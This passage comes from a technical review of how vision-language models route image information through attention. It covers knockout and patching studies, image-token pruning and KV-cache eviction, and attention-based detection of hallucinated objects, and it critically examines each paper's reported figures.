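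| Last prompt token to the image | – | Almost none, apart from a slight drop for questions about location |

The last prompt token, from which the model predicts its answer, therefore seems to get image information mainly through the question tokens, which attend to the image in earlier layers.

Zhang and colleagues split the image tokens into those covering the objects in the question and all the others, to find out why information moves from the image to the question tokens in two stages. Blocking attention to the other tokens caused most of the first drop, and blocking attention to the object tokens caused most of the second. They conclude that general information about the image enters the question tokens in the lower layers, object-specific information follows in the middle layers, and the combined result reaches the last position in higher layers.

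The evidence for the second stage is stronger. Most objects cover less than half of a picture, so blocking the tokens outside the object usually cuts off many more tokens than blocking those on it, which could explain some of the first drop. The vision encoder has also mixed information between tokens, so a token outside the object may still carry information about it. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first drop was much weaker.

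High-norm image tokens, which can act as sinks, don't explain the two stages. These tokens have unusually long vectors when they leave the encoder, and they make up about 3 of the 576 tokens per image. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test without them and got the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues found further support for this order of events by converting the last token's hidden state into word probabilities at every layer. Around the middle of the network, just after the question tokens had received information from the image, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near 0 to between 20% and 70%. Later layers mostly switched to the capitalized form. Information followed the same route in three other LLaVA models and on two benchmarks that require outside knowledge, although all four models use the same image encoder.

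### Describing a picture from the prompt's text tokens

One-word answers need little from an image. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) instead asked a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, to describe 80 photographs. The prompt text made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the generated tokens. This was surprising because "describe the image" contains no information about the image.

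They then blocked attention in two ways and compared the new descriptions with the originals. A language model listed the objects in each description, and the F1 score combined the share of original objects that the new description kept with the share of the new description's objects that were in the original. The score ranges from 0 (no shared objects) to 1 (identical objects), but the practical maximum was about 0.8 because the language model didn't always list the same objects for similar descriptions.

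When the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image at any layer, F1 was still 0.4. In one example, the model correctly described a black cat in a white sink but left out the tap, the toothpaste and the mouthwash. In another, it described a marine's white cap as black. The generated tokens must have got the main content of these pictures through the prompt's text tokens, since they had no other access to it.

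F1 fell to 0 when the prompt's text tokens couldn't attend to the image, even though the generated tokens still could. Kaduri and colleagues take this to confirm that the text tokens hold a compressed description of the image. However, the outputs in their examples were repeated apologies or statements that the model couldn't describe images. The model may not have detected that there was an image, which would make the answer wrong wherever the description was stored. The score of 0.4 is therefore better evidence about what the text tokens contain.

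The 60% share of attention is even weaker evidence. The text part of the prompt has 60 tokens by their count, far more than the short request needs, so it presumably includes standing instructions and formatting. One of those tokens is probably the text sink, which would account for much of this attention.

Attention to the image mattered most in the middle layers. When the model could attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the ceiling. Blocking attention to the image from layer 40 onwards had little effect. In the middle layers, the generated tokens' attention also peaked on the object or within one token of it for up to 73% of 231 objects.

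Kaduri and colleagues used these results to build a smaller context for follow-up questions. The model first processes the image with the prompt "describe the image". It then answers later questions using that prompt's text tokens and the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention at each layer. They say this context is 20 times smaller than the full one and keeps 96% of its performance. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 81.5% with the smaller context and 84.8% with the full one, which matches the 96% figure. By the token counts given with those results, 201 and 1,695, the context is about eight times smaller, not 20.

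Neither part of the smaller context is enough alone. With only the text tokens, the model scored 61.0% on MME, where guessing gives 50%. With only the top 2% of image tokens, an even smaller set, it scored 62.4%, and with both it scored 77.2%. The text tokens evidently hold a rough summary of the image, and the model still needs some image tokens for details.

### A late spike in attention that does nothing

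*From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the route also exists in models that take video with sound. It first examines the attention scores of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B as the model answers multiple-choice questions. Through most of the model's 36 layers, the last prompt token attended mainly to text. At layer 31, its attention to the video spiked and stayed high until the final layer.

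Most of the attention went to a few tokens, generally the first one in a frame. These were visual attention sinks, and as in LLaVA-1.5-7B, they had extreme values in the same dimensions as the text sink. In an attention profile, attention to these tokens could look like the model using the video one last time before answering.

The researchers then blocked attention from layer 31 to the end and measured accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench, a benchmark about people speaking in videos.

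| Block from layer 31 on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24 |
| Last token to video | 42.24 |
| All text tokens to video | 42.31 |
| All text tokens to video and sound | 42.52 |

Three different blocks each changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points, so the spike can't have mattered much to these answers. Some individual answers may still have changed, since gains and losses can cancel. A study that averaged attention over the late layers would have reported a strong reliance on the video.

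To find where the video does matter, Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked attention in seven layers at a time, moving through the network. Information from the video and sound reached the question tokens in the middle layers, and the question tokens passed the result to the last token in the late layers. The model relied mostly on the video for questions that could be answered from the picture, and on both video and sound for questions about what somebody said. The larger Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and two versions of Video-SALMONN2 Plus showed the same overall pattern.

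This confirms in newer models that information flows from the image to the question to the answer, as Zhang and colleagues found in LLaVA, and that late layers contribute little, as Kaduri and colleagues found in InternVL2. It also shows that information from sound follows the same route.

### Later tokens collect what comes before them

Question tokens may have this role only because they usually come after the image. Under the causal mask, tokens near the end of the prompt can attend to nearly all of it, which makes them convenient places to combine information. Changing the order of the prompt tests this explanation.

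Abhinandan and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3-VL-8B, using 250 image-question pairs that they didn't select for correct answers. At all 36 layers, they stopped the answer position from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch of text. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| The answer position can't attend to | Image first, question last | Question first, image last |
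|---|---|---|
| The question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| The image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| Random text, same length as the blocked span | −0.8 | +0.4 |

The answer depended on whichever part of the input came last. When the question came first, the image tokens could attend to it and pass on information from it, so blocking the direct link to the question did no harm. The random control shows that this kind of block does little damage by itself.

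The same rule holds for prompts with several inputs. Suharitdamrong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni four candidate images, then a question, then a sound clip to match with one of the images (or four candidate clips and one image). Information flowed from both the candidates and the question to the final clip or image, but not between the candidates and the question. It then flowed from the final clip or image to the last token. Information also flowed from the candidates to the letters of the answer options, and from there to the last token. The question tokens no longer collected the candidates' information, because another input came after them.

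Within a multiple-choice question, the options often play this role. Kim and colleagues found that the last token drew mostly on the words of the correct option and very little on the rest of the question. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B choose between two nearly identical Italian descriptions of a video. Information from the video entered mainly at these descriptions. Nouns were important entry points, and verbs mattered more when the descriptions differed in the order of events.

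*Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) examined how 14 models handle prompts with several questions about one scene. It reports that the tokens of earlier questions carry visual context to later ones and help direct their attention to the right part of the image. An attention map for the last question may therefore partly reflect earlier questions that someone reading the map would not consider.

### When the model reasons before it answers

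Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested whether the question tokens collect enough information for a model to write its answer without further access to the image. They let Qwen2.5-VL-32B read the question with full access to the image and blocked access only while it wrote the answer. They found that the information was enough for short answers but not for reasoning. In the main tests, the model counted objects in artificial scenes or photographs.

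Blocking reduced accuracy when the model reasoned step by step before answering, but caused no measurable loss when it gave only the number. In the artificial scenes, a block that began after 32 generated tokens caused about two thirds as much loss as one from the start, while a block that began after 64 caused little. The step-by-step instruction alone wasn't responsible, because blocking caused no loss when the model received the same instruction but answered immediately.

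The loss depended on whether the necessary details were already in the text. If the prompt listed the colours of the objects, the model could count them without attending to the image. A list without the colours, or unrelated text of the same length, didn't have this effect. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that removing the image halfway through QVQ's reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly.

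Osaka and colleagues also replaced the image's cached keys and values with those from another scene. Swapping them before the model had written down the colours shifted its answers towards the count in the other scene, while swapping them afterwards had less effect. The model could attend to an image throughout, so the result doesn't depend on blocking attention.

### Routes that take over when another is blocked

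A block that changes nothing seems to show that the model doesn't use the connection. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. They combined knockout with patching, which inserts hidden states from one run of the model into another:

1. Take two images for which the same question has different answers, such as a dog and a cat with "what animal is this?", and run the model on both.
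2. Run it on the first image again, but replace the hidden states of the question tokens with those from the second run.
3. Check which image the answer fits. If it fits the second, the model has relied on the question tokens. If it fits the first, it has relied on the image tokens.

The table compares both methods for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs. Patching covers the question tokens at all layers, and the knockout columns show accuracy changes in percentage points.

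| Task | Patching: answer follows the question tokens | Knockout: last token to image | Knockout: question tokens to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Position of one object relative to another | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position of an object in the picture | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For the two tasks about position, the methods consistently indicate that information travels through the question tokens. Their results conflict for the object-naming task. The answer followed the image tokens in 96.7% of cases, so the last token must normally get the object's identity directly from them, but blocking this direct link did not hurt performance.

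Salazar and colleagues found that the question tokens also hold a copy of the information about the object. They replaced the photograph with random noise and inserted the question tokens' hidden states from a run with the real photograph. The model still named the object correctly in 81.9% of cases. It can therefore use this copy when the direct link to the image is missing. This means that blocking attention (knockout) tests whether a model needs a connection, while inserting hidden states from another run (patching) better shows whether the model normally relies on it.

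Patching also has a weakness, because it gives the model two sources that contradict each other. It shows which source the output matches, but the other source could still contribute when the two agree.

Differences in prompts may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, information about the object also began to travel through the question tokens. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types name two options, which would favour the indirect route they found.

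The effect of blocking attention also depends on the model. Blocking the question tokens' access to the image didn't reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at naming coloured shapes. The same block lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 100% to 24.5%, its score without an image. Salazar and colleagues left the prompt's formatting tokens unblocked, and these may have carried some of the information in Qwen3-VL. Findings about the importance of question tokens in LLaVA-1.5 therefore can't be assumed to apply to newer models.

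Researchers can deal with fallback routes by blocking every connection except those that seem important. Kim and colleagues did this with a LLaVA-NeXT-7B model they had fine-tuned on video. They kept 42% of its attention connections and cut all direct links from the last token to the video. Accuracy on TVBench, a benchmark about the order of events, was 51.2%, compared with 51.5% for the intact model. When they kept the same number of connections but chose them at random, accuracy was 40.1%.

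The researchers chose the connections by studying TVBench, which could have inflated the result, but the result was similar on a second benchmark (29.2%, compared with 30.2% for the intact model and 23.1% at random). The selected connections are therefore enough for nearly all of the model's performance, though the test doesn't show that the intact model uses only those connections.

### Unfamiliar states and lucky guesses

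Models don't encounter these blocks during training, so a drop in performance can mean either that the answer needed the blocked information or that the model reached a state it can't handle. The latter may have happened when InternVL2 began to apologise. Random controls help, but they are often milder than the block they are meant to check. A control that cuts off a short stretch of text leaves most of the prompt intact, whereas cutting off the image can remove hundreds of tokens.

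The choice of samples can also exaggerate the effect of a block. Zhang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues ran their main knockout experiments only on questions that the model had answered correctly. This avoids cases where the model never understood the image, but it keeps lucky guesses. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B scores 42% on four-option questions. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, it would know 23% of the answers and guess another 19% correctly, so nearly half of the selected questions would be lucky guesses. Any change that made it guess again would lower accuracy on those questions, whether or not the blocked tokens contained useful information.

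This is a bigger problem for the size of a drop than for its location. These studies found drops at the same layers across tasks and models, and there is no obvious reason why random disturbance would cause that. Abhinandan and colleagues also found clear effects without selecting correct answers.

Kim and colleagues checked wrong answers separately by tracking the probability of the wrong option on questions about opposite actions, such as standing up and sitting down. Information travelled from the video to the question and on to the last token much as it did for correct answers. The errors seemed to arise earlier, while the video tokens were exchanging information between frames, which would mean that the model passed on information that was already wrong.

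## Experiments that discard image tokens or their cached keys and values

Engineers discard image tokens to save computation and memory, since these tokens make up most of the prompt. Although attention knockout is designed to study the model and this is not, tests of discarding tokens also show what the model needs. If a model stays accurate after losing most of its image tokens at some layer, its later layers didn't need those tokens, at least for the questions tested.

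### FastV: dropping half the image after two layers

In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed FastV, the method that most later studies use as a baseline. They recorded the attention of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer tokens on 1,000 image-text pairs. In the first two layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a system-prompt token. The extreme imbalance described earlier began in the third layer. They suggest that a few "anchor" tokens in the text collect the image's information in the early layers, and that later layers read it from those tokens.

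FastV ranks the image tokens at a chosen layer by the average attention they receive from all other tokens, then drops a chosen percentage of them, lowest-ranked first, from every later layer. Dropping half of them after layer 2 reduces computation by 45%. The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two captioning benchmarks (Nocaps and Flickr30k) and two question-answering benchmarks.

| Image tokens dropped | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
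|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| 50%, after layer 2 | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| 75%, after layer 2 | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| 90%, after layer 2 | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |
| 90%, at random before layer 1 | 7.0 | 53.2 | 66.8 | 34.7 |

The model can do without half of its image tokens after layer 2, but this result is little evidence that attention chose the right half. In a separate test with a retrained model, dropping a random half after layer 2 gave 99.5 on Nocaps and 78.2 on A-OKVQA, while choosing the half by attention ranking gave 100.1 and 78.4. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often look alike, so almost any half will cover most of its content.

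Dropping text tokens did far more damage. When Chen and colleagues dropped the first half of the system prompt, the Nocaps score fell to 17.5 and the model stopped giving valid answers to the two question benchmarks. That half contains the text sink, so the damage doesn't prove the removed tokens held information.

### Removing the whole image midway

In *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) keep every image token up to a certain layer and remove all of them after it, so they don't need to rank the tokens. To choose the layer, they try the removal on a small sample of questions and take the first layer where the model's output probabilities stay close to the original ones.

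Lin and colleagues use the term "information migration" for a process in which the question and answer tokens absorb the visual information and the later layers work from those tokens. They tested the idea on LLaVA-1.5-7B by removing the image tokens halfway through its 32 layers. On the MME benchmark, the model scored 1,872 with image tokens in only the first 16 layers, 1,866 with image tokens throughout, and 971 without an image. With a blank white image in the first 16 layers it scored 845, lower than with no image, so the early layers must have passed on something from the blank image that made the later layers less accurate.

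This agrees with the knockout experiments, but how early the transfer finishes depends on the model and the task. In Sammani and Deligiannis's removal test on WeMath, Qwen3-VL-8B still needed its image tokens more than halfway through the network.

The withdrawal experiment doesn't rank image tokens, so it also can't show that attention ranks them well. The image's total share of attention is separate from how that share is divided among image tokens. A late layer might place 5% of its attention on the image because it no longer needs the image, while an early layer might place much more there but spread it over the wrong patches. Lin and colleagues show one such error, in which FastV dropped tokens on a bottle relevant to the question and kept tokens on an irrelevant cake.

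### How well attention chooses

*Beyond Text-Visual Attention* examined which image tokens are kept when they are ranked by the attention they receive from the last prompt token. Across 1,000 image-text pairs in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the kept tokens tended to come from late in the image sequence, which corresponds to the bottom of the picture. The paper attributes this to rotary position encoding, which biases attention towards nearby tokens. The question follows the image, so the bottom rows are closest to it. The bias was strongest in the shallow layers, where pruning saves the most computation.

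To test whether the tokens that received the most attention were also the useful ones, the researchers kept only one quarter of the image sequence at a time. In the shallow layers, the model did best with tokens from the centre of the picture, although those from the bottom received the most attention. The difference shrank beyond layer 10.

Removing the position encoding from the ranking improved results on every benchmark, but random selection still did better on some, particularly POPE. The question's attention was also spread rather evenly across tokens, which makes it hard to tell important ones from the rest. In the vision encoder, by contrast, about 80% of the attention from a special summary token went to the top 20% of tokens.

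The paper's own method, VisPruner, therefore selects tokens before they reach the language model. It keeps some tokens that the encoder attends to strongly, then fills the remaining places with others that differ from one another. The last two columns of the table give the average score on ten benchmarks as a percentage of the full model's.

| Tokens kept | POPE, FastV | POPE, VisPruner | VizWiz, FastV | VizWiz, VisPruner | Average, FastV | Average, VisPruner |
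|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 85.9 | 85.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 128 | 59.6 | 84.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 85.4% | 99.6% |
| 64 | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 75.9% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 32.5 | 72.7 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 64.1% | 91.5% |

VisPruner relies on the vision encoder's attention, not the question, to select image tokens, yet it outperforms a method that uses the question. However, *LearnPruner* (2026) reports that vision encoders often attend strongly to plain background, and that randomly chosen foreground tokens work about as well as those with the most encoder attention.

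The evidence on random selection is mixed. When *Pruning All-Rounder* (2024) kept 10%, 20% or 30% of the image tokens, FastV's ranking beat random selection by a large margin. Adding noise to the ranking with five different random seeds produced some selections that were better than the original. With five attempts, some improvement could come from luck, but the result shows that the highest-scoring tokens aren't always the best set.

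Ranking image tokens by attention scores each token separately. If ten neighbouring patches show the same stretch of wall, they tend to get similar scores, so pruning tends to keep or discard them all, although one would be enough. *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found such clusters among high-attention tokens, as well as fixed positions that score highly across images. *Feather the Throttle* (2024) addresses both problems by correcting the ranking for position and adding a grid of evenly spaced tokens, which guarantees some coverage of the whole image.

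The choice of layer also matters. In the same study, pruning after layer 8 instead of layer 3 with the corrected ranking improved performance on locating objects by 63%. *LearnPruner* found that text tokens attend to the regions they describe in the middle layers, while uninformative regions absorb most of the attention in shallow and deep layers. This matches the surveys of recent models. FastV takes its scores from an early layer, where they are least useful. Averaging over all layers, which *E2S-Pruner* (2026) calls the conventional approach, mixes useful scores from the middle layers with less useful ones from the shallow and deep layers.

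### Benchmarks that need little of the image

Some of these accuracy figures would stay high under almost any method of discarding tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions, stayed at about 35 when Chen and colleagues dropped 90% of the image tokens, whether by attention or at random. On VizWiz, the model did slightly better with 32 tokens chosen by FastV than with all 576, although the same selection sharply lowered its POPE score. On MME, it scored 52% of its usual total with no image.

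A stable score on such a benchmark shows only that the questions don't depend on the missing tokens. The questions may need just the gist of the picture, or the model may be guessing from the text. Captions are more demanding because they cover the whole image. The Nocaps captioning score fell by more than a quarter when the MMMU score didn't change. With 90% of the tokens gone, choosing which to drop by attention after layer 2 scored far better on Nocaps than dropping them at random before layer 1, but worse on Flickr30k, the other captioning benchmark.

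### Evicting entries from the cache

FastV removes tokens during prefill, while the model processes the prompt. Cache eviction deletes some of the stored keys and values after prefill. By then the question tokens have been able to attend to the whole image at every layer, so eviction tests only what the model needs while it generates text. Kaduri and colleagues' compressed context works on a similar principle.

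An eviction method has to score the cached entries and decide how many each layer may keep. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *AirCache*, score the image with only a few words of the question. They take the last question token, find the token it attends to most, and keep every question token that receives at least 90% as much. With $E$ for this set, $I_j$ is the score of image token $j$, and $r_\ell$ is the fraction of image entries that layer $\ell$ keeps:

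$$I_j = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} a_{ij}, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{u_\ell + g_\ell}{2}\, r$$

Here $r$ is the overall budget, $u_\ell$ is the layer's total attention to the image, and $g_\ell$ is the skewness of its scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. Both $u_\ell$ and $g_\ell$ are relative to the other layers. If the overall budget is 10% and a layer has $u_\ell = 1.6$ and $g_\ell = 1.0$, it keeps 13% of its image entries.

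When LLaVA-OneVision-7B could keep only 1% of its cached image entries, its score depended on both which tokens were used to rank the entries and how the budget was split among layers. With the full method, it scored 73.2 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. Ranking the entries with all the text tokens lowered the score to 65.7, and ranking them with image tokens lowered it to 59.2. Splitting the budget equally among the layers gave 69.9.

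Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *TGV-KV*, give each layer a budget in proportion to the attention its text tokens place on the image. Instead of selecting a few question words, they weight each text token $i$ by $w_i$, the average attention it receives from the text tokens after it:

$$s_j = \sum_{i} w_i\, a_{ij}$$

A text sink before the image gets a large weight here, but it can't distort the ranking because the causal mask keeps it from attending to any image token. The method deletes text entries only when the budget is too small to hold them all. AirCache gives its budget as a percentage of the image entries, while TGV-KV uses a percentage of the whole cache.

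| Method and model | Benchmark | Full cache | 10% kept | 5% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirCache, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | DocVQA | 87.0 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 73.2 |
| AirCache, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | TextVQA | 76.0 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| TGV-KV, Qwen3-VL-8B | DocVQA | 95.1 | 93.2 | 88.0 | – |
| TGV-KV, Qwen3-VL-8B | TextVQA | 82.1 | 79.4 | 72.0 | – |
| TGV-KV, LLaVA-1.5-7B | TextVQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 33.9 | – |

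These losses are small for questions about fine print. Choosing entries by attention also worked better than choosing them at random. When Liu and colleagues deleted image entries at random until 20% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's cache remained, the model's TextVQA score fell from 47.9 to 40.4. When they ranked entries by the attention received from the text and kept the same number in every layer, the score was 47.8. Attention may work better here than in FastV because eviction scores entries separately in each layer, including the middle ones. Deleting text entries first lowered the score to 4.4, even with the system prompt protected.

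The last row of the table is for a budget of 10% of the cache. In a prompt of 651 tokens, like the one used earlier for LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is 65 entries, but the text alone needs 75. A layer with an average budget would then keep no image entries, yet the model retained 93% of its TextVQA score. Most of the image information it needed must have reached the text tokens during prefill. On TextCaps, where the model writes a whole caption, the same budget cut the score from 100.3 to 63.6.

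Short answers don't reveal the damage from eviction because the model predicts the first answer token at the end of prefill, before any cache entries are evicted. Huang and colleagues point out that a benchmark whose answers depend on that token can't distinguish one eviction method from another. On MME and the multiple-choice test MMBench, every method they tried matched the full cache even with 1% of the image entries left.

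This undermines a comparison that Liu and colleagues use to argue for eviction over token pruning. With a budget equivalent to 32 tokens, TGV-KV left LLaVA's scores on MME and POPE unchanged and lowered its GQA score by only 0.3 points, while most of the pruning methods lost several points. But MME and POPE consist of yes-or-no questions, and GQA answers are usually one or two words. AirCache's comparison on chart questions, which need longer answers, is more convincing. With 10% of the image kept, LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 79.9 with eviction and 47.7 with FastV, compared with 80.3 for the full model.

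### Importance changes while the model writes

Both eviction methods score the image once, at the end of prefill. *KVCapsule* (Huang, Srikrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores remain valid as the answer is generated. It compared the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention at several decoding steps. The set at the first step overlapped by only 0.16 with the sets at steps 5 and 10, and by 0.25 with those at steps 20, 40 and 60. If the overlap is the fraction of shared tokens, two random sets would score 0.10 on average. Later sets were more stable, with an overlap of 0.71 between steps 10 and 40.

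This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that attention to the image varies with the word the model is writing. The exact figures are less certain, because the table of overlaps may cover only one or a few examples. The paper's analysis uses 500 examples, but three values (0.25, 0.33 and 0.42) fill 12 of the table's 20 cells, and averages over hundreds of examples would rarely repeat so often.

KVCapsule avoids the problem by keeping every token recoverable. It stores some of the image keys, uses a small trained network to rebuild the rest, and compresses the values into a smaller set of combinations. This cuts the stored image entries by about 60%. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 1,708 on MME and 73.8 on LLaVABench, which requires open-ended answers. With the full cache, it scored 1,736 and 74.8.

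FastV's scores fell sharply in the same comparison, to 561 on MME and 22.3 on LLaVABench. Missing visual detail can't fully explain this, because FastV also scored 0 on MMBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where guessing would have earned some points. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Two other methods that discard tokens permanently, SparseVLM and PruMerge, scored 72.0 and 73.4 on LLaVABench with Qwen3-VL-8B, close to KVCapsule's 73.8. So although attention seems to shift during an answer, the tokens discarded at this compression are rarely essential later.

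Another way to avoid deleting tokens is to merge them. In LightKV, Chen and colleagues (a different team from FastV's) combine similar neighbouring image tokens during prefill. With 55% of the tokens left, the image cache was half its usual size and general performance held up. The method weights each image token by its attention to the prompt, which it uses as a sign of relevance. However, if the question comes after the image, only the system prompt can guide the merging.

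### What the keys show

Image keys compress well because they resemble one another. Huang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between image keys of 0.99 in the first layer, 0.87 at layer 10 and 0.66 at layer 20. For image values, it was between 0.30 and 0.40 in the same layers. Similar keys tend to produce similar logits, which may help to explain why attention in the early layers separates image tokens so poorly. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average image key in their test for sinks because image keys are so similar.

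Image keys and values also depend little on the rest of the prompt. *VLCACHE* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stores an image's keys and values from one request and reuses them in another, where different tokens come before the image. Accuracy was nearly the same as with full recomputation when only 2–5% of the image tokens were recomputed. These were the earliest image tokens, chosen because errors there spread to all later tokens.

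In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared image keys with text keys to explain why models often rely more on text than on images. They measured the distance between the two groups in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two sets of vectors have the same distribution. The discrepancy was between 0.57 and 0.95 for image and text keys, and at most 0.09 for two halves of the same group. The separation persisted in later layers. They argue that queries, shaped mainly by training on text, match text keys better, so text tokens receive more attention.

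The distance alone doesn't establish this. If $\delta$ is the difference between the average image key and the average text key, a query's average logit differs between the two groups by $q \cdot \delta / \sqrt{d}$. This difference can be positive or negative, so image keys could be far from text keys and still receive more attention. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models to bring the groups closer together, and their method scored best or joint best on all 14 benchmarks for each model. But the method gives image and text tokens separate trainable adjustments to the keys, which could help for other reasons.

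The preference for text looks stronger or weaker depending on the measure. According to *When Language Overrules* (2025), a text token in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives about 33 times as much attention as an image token. But the image tokens together receive 54% of the attention, because there are about 3,600 of them and only 119 text tokens.

In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) replaced image tokens with text vectors in PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google. For each of eight words in an image's caption, they found the most similar image token at the model's input and put the word's vector in its place. Attention to those positions rose in the early, middle and late layers. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, so the increase must come from the difference between text and image vectors. But the most similar image token may share little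 meaning with the word, because text and image vectors are almost at right angles when they enter the language model. The result is still more direct evidence of a preference for text than the distance between keys, because the same positions received more attention when they held text vectors.

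## Studies that use attention to spot hallucinated objects

A model describing the kitchen photograph might mention a chair that isn't there. If it wrote "chair" because kitchens usually have chairs, it may have attended less to the image at that word than at "mug", which is in the photograph. Several studies test whether this difference in attention can distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones.

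### Captions, CHAIR and POPE

Most of these studies use photographs from COCO, a dataset that lists which objects from 80 categories each image contains. The model describes the photographs, and a tool called CHAIR, introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), looks for object words in the captions. CHAIR labels an object as real if it is on the image's list and as hallucinated if it isn't. It also gives two hallucination rates:

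$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15.6% of the objects mentioned were hallucinated (CHAIR<sub>I</sub>) and 53.0% of the captions contained at least one hallucinated object (CHAIR<sub>S</sub>).

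The labels contain some errors because CHAIR matches words regardless of context. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) excludes "orange" because CHAIR repeatedly counted the colour as the fruit. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to label the objects instead.

To test a detector, researchers record the model's attention at the step that produces each object word, then measure how well that attention separates real objects from hallucinated ones. They usually report AUROC, which is the same whichever group counts as positive. Average precision, another common measure, depends heavily on that choice.

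POPE tests one object at a time with questions such as "Is there a car in this image?". A wrong answer counts as a hallucination, and researchers examine the attention at the answer. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 3,339 right answers and 217 wrong ones. A detector that accepted every answer as correct would have been 94% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of a detector here.

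### The summed visual attention ratio

Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 2,000 COCO images, which gave them 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words. For each word, they computed the image's share of attention in every head, averaged it over the heads of a layer and added up layers 5 to 18. They call the result the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR):

$$\text{SVAR}_{5\text{–}18} = \sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

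Here $i$ is the last token before the object word, since the model predicts the word from that position. The layer numbers start at 0, so the sum covers 14 layers and can't exceed 14.

They chose the range by examining the model's layers. Layers 5 to 26 consistently attended to the image. When they converted the image tokens' hidden states into words, the words were mostly unrelated to the picture up to layer 18 and matched it from layer 19 to 26. They take this to mean that object words collect visual information in the earlier stage and the model interprets it in the later one.

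In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average SVAR was 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones, or 12% and 9% of attention per layer. The difference is far too large to be chance, but judging from the test statistics, it is only about 0.9 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a good deal. Shikra, MiniGPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 also had higher average SVARs for real objects.

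As a detector, SVAR had an AUROC of 0.74, about 0.09 higher than internal confidence. That earlier method checks whether any image token's hidden state can be converted into the object's name. SVAR's average precision of 0.88 is inflated because real objects were the positive group and made up 70% of the sample. When Chen and colleagues tested SVAR on the same model with hallucinated objects as the positive group, its average precision was 0.52, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

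Jiang and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the 448 separate shares from the heads in layers 5 to 18, which raised AUROC to 0.90. A network trained on layers 0 to 4 did almost as well (0.896), and one trained on layers 19 to 26 reached 0.87. A trained detector can therefore separate hallucinated objects from real ones using layers at almost any depth, even though the simple sum was designed for the middle layers.

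Their correction method raises the attention logits of all image tokens in layers 5 to 18 while the model writes. For image token $j$, it adds the average size of the token's logits over all heads, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$s^{(\ell,h)}_{ij} \leftarrow s^{(\ell,h)}_{ij} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H}\left|s^{(\ell,h')}_{ij}\right|$$

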